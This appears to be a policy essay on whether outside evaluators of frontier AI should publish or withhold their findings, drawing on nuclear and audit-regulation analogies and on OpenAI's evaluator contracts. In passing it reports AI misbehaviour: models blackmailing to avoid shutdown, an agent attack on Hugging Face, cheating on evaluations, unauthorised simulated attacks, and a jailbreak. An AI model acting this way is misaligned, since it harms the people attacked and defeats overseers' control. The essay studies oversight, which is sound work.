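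INPO's defenders think secrecy is essential to its work, and a court has accepted a version of their argument. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, used freedom-of-information law to seek INPO reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reports drew on frank comments from plant workers who expected confidentiality. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold the reports.

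But INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a plant to close. The commission publishes its inspection findings and requires operators to report significant incidents to it, usually in public documents. The public therefore learns about accidents and broken rules from the regulator, even though INPO keeps its reviewers' opinions and ratings private.

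The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that private criticism can need a regulator behind it. In Rees's account, INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, criticised the plant privately for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Their departure showed that pressure from fellow executives was powerful by then, but it came only after the regulator had closed the plant.

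### What AI has in place of these pressures

Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, legislators put pressure on the whole industry, and OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. Chief executives also watch one another closely, as Altman showed when he matched Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators within days. The industry's Frontier Model Forum could in principle hold a private meeting where each chief executive saw the others' results.

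Such a meeting would work less well than INPO's because frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas most nuclear operators sold electricity in different regions and lost little by helping one another. A rival's failure may damage the industry, but other developers may also gain the rival's customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced a similar difficulty when it recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies had more reason than nuclear operators to hide their technology from one another.

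The developers don't appear to have a jointly owned insurer that charges more for bad safety practices, or a law that makes them share the cost of one another's accidents. No federal agency licenses frontier models or keeps inspectors at the companies. State attorneys general can demand documents and sue, but Bonta began investigating OpenAI only after its agents had attacked another company. The board committee that the Accord calls for comes closest to being able to force managers to act on a private report, and its members work for the same shareholders as the managers do.

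Insurers could close some of these gaps by asking for an evaluator's private report before they cover a developer, and large customers could do the same before they sign a contract. Until they do, a developer risks little by ignoring a confidential finding, and the low repair rate in the example above seems more realistic than the high one.

### When a weak test makes headlines

AI evaluators also have no standard comparable to the one INPO's reviewers use to judge whether a nuclear plant is well run. Supporters of confidentiality argue that publishing the results of immature tests misleads people.

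Supporters of confidentiality could cite the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2025 its researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its developers don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they found that many of the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and had weak theoretical foundations, and that people often exaggerated the results. They compared this work to research in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language.

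The best-known example of exaggeration comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 its researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that when a model found a harmless way to avoid the shutdown, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers blocked it by adding that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept doing this until the harmful option was the best one left.

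News headlines reported that an AI system would resort to blackmail if people threatened to remove it, and the story reached Congress. Most of the coverage didn't make clear how hard the researchers had tried to get this behaviour. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, later cited the study as proof that it is easy to steer a model towards a "headline-grabbing result". The publicity alarmed some people more than the evidence justified and gave others a reason to dismiss the whole field. If Anthropic had kept the result internal, its engineers could still have used it as a warning.

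Lynch defended the study, saying he had wanted to educate people with as shocking a demonstration as possible and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, wrote that Anthropic had prominently described the artificial conditions whenever it discussed the result, and that the researchers were not necessarily to blame when others misread it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to AISI "lumping in" better work with worse. AISI had praised the control condition in a 2024 paper of his, and it acknowledged that its criticisms did not apply to every study.

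Lynch's answer concedes something, because a demonstration designed to shock will probably mislead some of the people it is meant to educate. But AISI could criticise these studies only because they were public. If a company's directors had read the same result in a private report, they would have had no such critic to warn them and might have made an expensive decision based on it. AISI wanted more rigorous research and did not suggest keeping results private.

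Tests that make a model look safe can be as weak as tests that make it look dangerous. Harry Mayne of Oxford University told Transformer that he and his colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations on many subjects and found that papers often claimed more than their evidence supported. If outside evaluators kept quiet, companies would still publish reassuring results in their system cards, so confidentiality would protect the public from false alarms but not from false reassurance.

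### Whether publication costs access

If evaluators lose access by publishing, companies can be expected to give more access to those who publish less. A 2026 pilot fits this prediction. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had deep access to internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but they had to use OpenAI's devices and be accompanied by its employees. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary.

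The same two organisations investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a much fuller report on it. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them more access as the work went on, despite the prospect of a public report. But the evaluators told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Publication may therefore do harm by changing what evaluators write as well as what companies show them.

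Companies have also published criticism of each other. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both released the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. It was much more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority but were easier to talk out of their safety training than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions on some tests of factual accuracy.

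Neither company stopped the other from publishing these results, and OpenAI said it found the exercise valuable. But the companies risked little. The models were already on sale, so anyone could have run similar tests, although each company relaxed some safety filters for the other. Neither saw the other's internal records or interviewed its staff. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which probably encouraged restraint. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by then and could present several of the faults as problems it was already fixing. The exercise shows that rivals can publish unwelcome findings about released products and stay on good terms. It gives little indication of whether a company would show an unreleased model, or the records of a failed safeguard, to someone who intended to publish.

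OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are a better test because they combine sensitive access with public reports. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data, and will publish two reports. OpenAI signed the agreements on the day California sued it, so the threat of legal action did not deter it. However, it had been negotiating for weeks, and any effect of the suit is more likely to appear in later contracts. The access falls short of what Altman promised in September, as thezvi points out. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have kept that promise if the evaluators had agreed to publish nothing.

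In all of these cases the company agreed, and refusals seldom become public. Even if the prospect of publication had deterred nine companies out of ten, the public record would still consist mainly of reports on the tenth. Evaluators could make this deterrent effect easier to assess by publishing how many requests for access they make each year, on what terms, and how many of those requests companies refuse.

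## The case for a public summary and a fuller private report

Under tiered disclosure, the evaluator publishes its conclusions and their limits, and gives the evidence to a board committee or a government. In the hypothetical test of 40 company networks, the public would learn how many attacks the model completed with its safeguards off and on, why the figure with safeguards off is probably too low, and that simple rewording could defeat the safeguards. A government would also receive the rewording itself and the records of every run.

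METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI took roughly this form. Government testers work this way too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it cannot release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings also inform the government's dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

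The argument for this compromise is that the public mostly needs the conclusions, while most of the harm from publishing comes from the evidence, which contains nearly all of the attack methods, trade secrets and remarks by nervous engineers. A customer choosing between two models needs to know that one company's monitoring misses a third of serious incidents, but does not need the log of each incident. A summary could therefore keep most of the pressure on the company while doing much less harm. Giving an official the full report also discourages the evaluator from softening the summary, because the official might notice. This check disappears if the company is the only private reader.

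Supporters of full publication can reply with Cotra's point that readers without the evidence have to accept the evaluator's judgement calls. Whoever writes the summary also chooses which facts to include, and outsiders cannot tell whether the recipient of the private report acted on the omitted facts.

Supporters of confidentiality may consider a summary the worst thing to publish. It contains the part that makes headlines and omits much of the detail that would put it in context. A plaintiff's lawyer would also learn from it that a longer report exists. The engineer who feared bad press would still have reason to fear it, since the finding her remark led to could appear in the summary.

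The first objection is strong against a one-line verdict but weaker against a summary that gives numbers, methods and reasons for doubt. The second objection applies to almost any publication. How much accountability remains depends on how good the summary is and on what whoever reads the private report can do.

### What the British and American institutes publish

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic had shown only to a limited group of organisations. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also gave it ten attempts at attacking a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

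AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A larger computing budget would probably have raised the scores. The model also failed on a second network built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. Readers get a good idea of the danger from this account without learning how to carry out an attack. But AISI did not cover the model's safeguards or say whether Anthropic had approved the text.

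The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same month. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap appeared to be about two months. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 74% on a well-known public set of programming problems, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

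CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It gave margins of error for its overall scores, listed its settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model correctly. It covered a wider range of skills than AISI did, and it made a direct comparison with the developer's claims, which the public rarely gets.

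However, CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company releases its models' weights, the numbers that make them work, so anyone can download and run them. AISI could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic allowed it to, and AISI presumably wants to test the next model too. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's earlier models and on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also compare those models with American ones.

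American developers give CAISI access to their models. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It said its agreements with developers were meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI, but it did not expressly mention informing the public. CAISI used to be more open about American models. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it joined AISI in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI still lists both evaluations among its publications.

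### Who decides what to publish

AISI formally decides which of its results to publish. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said in its policy that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of them, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It is part of a government department, so ministers could presumably overrule it.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that US administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause and asked that CAISI resume publishing.

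On 23 July the two institutes released a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered another Moonshot model. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the same 32-step network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Either the pause had ended by then or it did not cover this kind of work.

The executive order made other tests even less public. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the order authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are advanced enough for a voluntary government review before release. The assessment is classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no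 outside experts to catch its errors. She wants federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, to assess models first.

In August the White House finished a voluntary testing framework but did not release it or disclose what it measures, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The group Protect Democracy sued, and the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). A government that keeps both the tests and the results secret provides only the private part of tiered disclosure.

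### What follows a bad result

AISI is not a regulator, and under its policy it is not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI had been unable to properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI considered the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. In six hours, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix.

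Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted that the new safeguards might be sound. He objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and that a company has no obligation to listen to government testers even when they find something serious. He added that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

The public did at least learn about the jailbreak. But the most important question was whether the repair worked, and AISI did not know. Finding out would have required another test, because AISI's existing evidence could not have answered the question even if published in full.

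AISI is willing to publish bad news. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Publicity may push a company to act, but AISI cannot order it to do so.

### The audit regulator's 12-month rule

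The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspection reports have two parts. Part I covers individual audits and is public from the start. The most serious category in Part I is for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion on the client's accounts or financial controls.

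In Part II, the PCAOB criticises the firm's quality controls, such as staff supervision, which are meant to prevent bad audits. By law, this part stays private at first. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the firm then has 12 months to show that it has dealt with the criticisms, and that they become public if it fails to satisfy the PCAOB. Before they are published, the firm can ask another regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to review the decision. According to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication means that the firm made too little effort and progress on those particular criticisms during the year.

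A rule like this can give a company more reason to repair a fault than immediate publication does. Suppose a repair costs $5 million, publicity about the fault would cost the company $8 million in lost business, and a repair after publication would win back only $3 million of that. If the finding stays private for good, the company saves money by doing nothing. If the evaluator publishes at once, the company loses the $8 million and would have to spend $5 million to recover $3 million. But if the evaluator will publish only if the fault remains, the company can spend $5 million to avoid losing $8 million. Immediate publication would also give the company a financial reason to repair the fault if a later repair won back more than it cost.

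The evaluator also has to recognise a sham repair. If a sham repair costs $1 million, the company's expected cost is $1 million plus $8 million times the chance that the evaluator detects it. A real repair is cheaper only if that chance is above 50%.

The 12-month rule also makes silence easier to interpret than it is in Dye's model. Once the year and any review are over, silence about a firm's quality controls means that inspectors either found nothing to criticise or were satisfied with the firm's fixes, and clients may not mind which. During the year, though, clients cannot tell a sound firm from one with serious unrepaired faults. The PCAOB warns readers not to assume that failings in Part I mean there are criticisms in Part II.

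### Whether audit firms changed

There is little evidence that the rule works. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reported that the two firms had drawn such criticism for a fourth year in a row. The PCAOB released Part II criticisms of nine other firms at the same time. Grant Thornton said it was addressing the findings through new policies, training and technology. Either these firms could tolerate the publicity or their faults were hard to fix within a year.

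Audit quality does not show a clear effect either. The share of inspected audits with the most serious kind of deficiency rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024 (Ho, 2025, *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*). The 12-month rule was in force throughout, so it cannot explain both the rise and the fall. In 2025 the rate at the four largest firms fell sharply. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) put the odds of that drop happening by chance at one in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient.

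A better study would compare firms that received private criticisms with similar firms that did not, and see whose later audits improved. Outside researchers would struggle to do this, because they can see only the firms that failed to fix their faults. The public record therefore makes the rule look less effective than it may be.

The PCAOB's mostly new board plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If the two-part report format stays the same, more of the inspectors' findings would then start out private.

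### Who could play the regulator's part in AI

Under a similar split for AI, a model's test results would become public at once. Criticisms of the company's monitoring or security would stay private until a deadline for repairs, much as security researchers often hold back a report on a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. Twelve months would be too long, because a company could replace a model before the public learned what was wrong with the safeguards around it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about eight months after GPT-5. A deadline of a few weeks would make more sense, though some faults are too dangerous to leave in place even that long.

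It is harder to find a recipient for the private report that has the PCAOB's powers. The PCAOB can demand an audit firm's records, fine the firm and bar it from auditing listed companies. It also decides for itself whether the firm has fixed a problem adequately, and it can publish without the firm's consent.

The board committees in the White House Accord might be able to force their company to fix a problem, but they have little reason to criticize it publicly, and nobody outside would know that a deadline had passed. A committee could usefully read the private report, but it should not decide whether the report stays private.

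The government institutes are more independent of the companies but have less power over them. CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although all five major American developers have agreed to let it test models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reported that in 2024 three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it asked for.

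Other parts of the American government can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether a CAISI test played any part. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban on foreign users chaotic and questioned the administration's capacity to oversee AI risks. Such an order is also too blunt for most of what an evaluator finds, such as a gap in monitoring, because an official who can only shut a model down or do nothing will usually do nothing about it.

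A contract signed before the work began could fill part of the gap. Under it, private criticisms would become public after, say, 60 days unless the evaluator had tested the repair and was satisfied with it. With such a contract for GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to give AISI time to test the final safeguards or accept a public statement that those safeguards were unverified. A company could still refuse to sign, and an evaluator who hoped to be invited back might accept a weak repair. Requiring the evaluator to publish a short account of how it tested the repair would make it harder to accept a weak one unnoticed.

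## Who controls the text of a published report

OpenAI's contracts with the outside organisations that test its models before release determine what those organisations can publish. The appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains extracts from some of these contracts. Under one of them, evaluators may use their results in academic publications if the use is non-commercial and reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information, but they must submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before they publish anything. The extract sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing.

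The definition of confidential information gives OpenAI almost as much control as the approval right does. It covers the evaluator's own "Work Product" as well as what the company tells the evaluator. If an evaluator designs a test, runs it and writes down that the model failed, that note is OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the contract are also confidential, so if OpenAI refused to approve a report, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to explain which clause had prevented publication.

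Results may remain restricted even after the model is released. The clause on publications treats a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, and it applies this rule to each version and snapshot. Evaluators often test an early snapshot, which the developer may keep changing until release, so the exact version they tested may never become public.

Another, milder extract ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets evaluators publish research results from any version that the general public can use. OpenAI called the extracts illustrative, so some evaluators may have had more freedom than others. Two years is a long time to wait for a warning about a model, because the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

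OpenAI said it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. It listed three reports published after such a review: METR's and the security company Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on o1. It also offers to pay evaluators, some of whom decline, and promises that payment never depends on the results. All of this may be true, but OpenAI's right under the contract is much broader than its stated purpose. Even a check for accuracy can lead to disputes. An evaluator might write that a model tried to deceive its user, and the company might reply that the model had only made a mistake.

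Other arrangements were possible at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) records a question to AI companies about the publication terms they gave evaluators. The possible answers included letting evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model was released, and letting them publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. A company could also have promised in advance to reproduce an independently written report in its own model card without redactions. OpenAI's clause is closest to publication after review, but it is stricter because OpenAI decides after the review whether to allow publication.

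### Reviewing a report that the company wrote

METR and Anthropic divide control of the text differently. On 28 October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR's list of its assessments includes two more such reviews. The first, from March 2026, covers Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the second, from May 2026, covers the part of a later risk report that deals with automated AI research. METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

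When an evaluator tests a model, its report may be the only detailed account of the results, so a company that can edit the report can control what the public learns about them. When an evaluator instead reviews a company's report, the company writes the argument and the evaluator writes a separate judgement of it, so readers who have both can see where they disagree. The company still chooses the evidence in its own report and may cut passages before publication. A reviewer who has read the full version can tell the public whether the missing passages mattered, which is more convincing than an assurance from the company.

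The terms on which a reviewer publishes a separate review limit how independent that review can be. METR's list marks the Anthropic reviews as partnerships, unlike its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR ran without the developer's involvement. The label indicates that Anthropic cooperated, but not whether it could ask for changes to METR's text.

### A right that OpenAI did not use

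When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it opened with a note on independence. The note disclosed that METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and would not extend to approving conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic.

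METR told readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some of METR's published findings about GPT-5.6 Sol were unflattering. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also undermined METR's main measurement, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both figures and said that neither was reliable. A communications department might have preferred to publish only one figure and leave out the doubts.

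Some of the conclusions that OpenAI could have blocked were in its favour. After reading about incidents that OpenAI had shared, METR said it was reassured about the company's ability to catch more dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had no reason to suppress that conclusion, so the evaluation gives only limited evidence of how the company would treat a damaging one drawn from its private records.

OpenAI also approved the note in which METR said that nothing important had changed. Even so, the note is probably true, since METR could have declined to publish and would risk its reputation by lying.

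 But readers have only METR's honesty to rely on here.

METR defended the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that they can reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. The agreement did give METR a lot of information, including the model's raw reasoning and the private incidents. But a right to remove trade secrets would have protected the same information without giving OpenAI power over conclusions about risk.

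### Why an unused right still matters

A company that would block only the worst one in 20 findings has a 60% chance of going through ten evaluations without blocking any, so a clean record over ten evaluations is weak evidence that it would never block one. That chance falls below 10% only after 45 evaluations. These figures assume that outsiders would hear about a blocked finding. If the evaluator has to keep the refusal secret, a clean public record is no evidence that the company hasn't blocked anything.

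An approval right can also change a report before the company reads it. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that worry about deterring developers influenced how they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish has a more immediate reason to be careful. It may choose to write "the safeguards had limitations" instead of "the safeguards failed" because it knows the company's legal department will approve the milder wording sooner. The company may then request no changes, and the evaluator can truthfully say so, even though the approval right affected the wording.

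Informal understandings depend on the people who made them and on the company's situation at the time. California sued OpenAI about five months after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer reviewing a similar report after the lawsuit would have more reason to use every right in the contract.

A company might reply that blocking a serious finding would be foolish, because news of the blocking would get out and do more damage than the finding itself. That risk does restrain the company if the evaluator is free to reveal that something was blocked. Later agreements differ considerably on whether evaluators may do so.

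### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026, under different publication terms. They found that OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face and that its system for monitoring agents had weaknesses.

Three people investigated the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC. The investigators had seven questions to answer about events between 7 and 13 July, although some of the agents' activity fell outside those dates. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

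Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) described another limit. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it and they had only six days on site in all. They acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's account of these limits comes from the investigators themselves.

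OpenAI could redact parts of the report, but the investigators were able to tell readers how narrow their work had been. This disclosure matters because a limit on scope leaves no visible gap in the text, so even a report with no redactions can omit what readers most want to know. The seven questions did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, for example, so there was no answer for OpenAI to redact.

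The monitoring pilot had more restrictive terms. OpenAI kept the 61-page report private and had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. The two organizations disclosed this restriction and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. They also said they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards.

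A reader of the summary therefore knows that OpenAI could remove material but, as in Dye's model, cannot tell whether it removed nothing, a few technical details or an important piece of evidence. If OpenAI removed very little, the rule harmed the company's reputation for openness.

One argument for keeping some redactions secret is that a black bar in a section on one safeguard might show an attacker where to look. The evaluators could avoid this by describing the redactions only in general terms, for example by writing that OpenAI had removed two passages and that neither affected their conclusions.

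### Apollo's terms

The agreements of November 2026 contain more detailed rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols for the four evaluators, with sections on resolving disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, and "publication and responsible disclosure periods". Responsible disclosure is the practice among security researchers of waiting for a flaw to be fixed before publishing it. The seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September already included time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

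Delaying a report can change what it says. If the company says it has repaired a safeguard during the delay, "the safeguard fails" may become "the safeguard failed, and the company has repaired it". This wording is fair if the evaluator has tested the repair. Otherwise, the report should attribute the claim to the company, as METR and Redwood did after the pilot.

Apollo plans two public reports on OpenAI. According to Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. One report will cover whether OpenAI's training gives models a reason to undermine human control, and the other will cover tests, the use of models inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would detect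 such behaviour. Both will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

This is a clear improvement on the 2025 extracts, which put no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, but it protects conclusions better than evidence. Suppose Apollo finds that one training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could not ask Apollo to remove the conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove details of the method as trade secrets. Readers would then have a serious claim with little evidence, along with Apollo's explanation that the evidence existed and that OpenAI had asked for its removal. They would not have had that explanation under the terms of the monitoring pilot.

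The rule can be hard to apply because evidence is often both confidential and embarrassing. If OpenAI gave confidentiality as the reason for a request, outsiders could not know whether it would have made the same request about a flattering result. Apollo could look for a pattern, and would have grounds to object if OpenAI let Apollo publish technical details that made OpenAI look good but removed similar details that made it look bad.

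A similar rule applies to the material that Apollo receives. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### What OpenAI has to confirm

Under its attestation rule, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it knows only from talking to OpenAI staff. OpenAI can therefore keep such a claim out of a report by declining to confirm it, whereas in the usual redaction process a company has to ask the evaluator to remove a sentence.

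The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may misremember an event or know only part of the story, and a formal statement is more reliable than a remark over lunch. Apollo can explain how a refusal limits its conclusions, and readers may then suspect that the remark was true and damaging.

But OpenAI may decline for other reasons. With California's lawsuit pending, its lawyers may be reluctant to let it attest to anything it does not have to. If OpenAI declined most requests, readers could learn little from any one refusal. OpenAI could also attest to a narrower statement than the one Apollo wanted. For example, an engineer might say that monitoring often failed during a training run, and OpenAI might confirm only that it failed on one date.

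OpenAI also decides which of its employees can discuss confidential matters with Apollo. According to an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

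### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

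If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee, however, belongs to the organisation under assessment.

The main weakness is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will have access to at least one such model during the six-week pilot. If they find that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in the internal one, the public report can include only the finding about released models, though the committee would learn the rest.

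This restriction is worse than the removal of a few technical details because internal models may be the most dangerous ones. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public. Companies also tend to use new models internally before they have finished testing them for release. The rule has a commercial reason, since competitors could learn what is coming from results about an unreleased model. Delaying publication would address much of that concern for models that OpenAI later releases, but some models are never released.

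Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models as they process information, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro reported that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. thezvi remarked that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire could publish excellent research without ever giving the public an independent opinion on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

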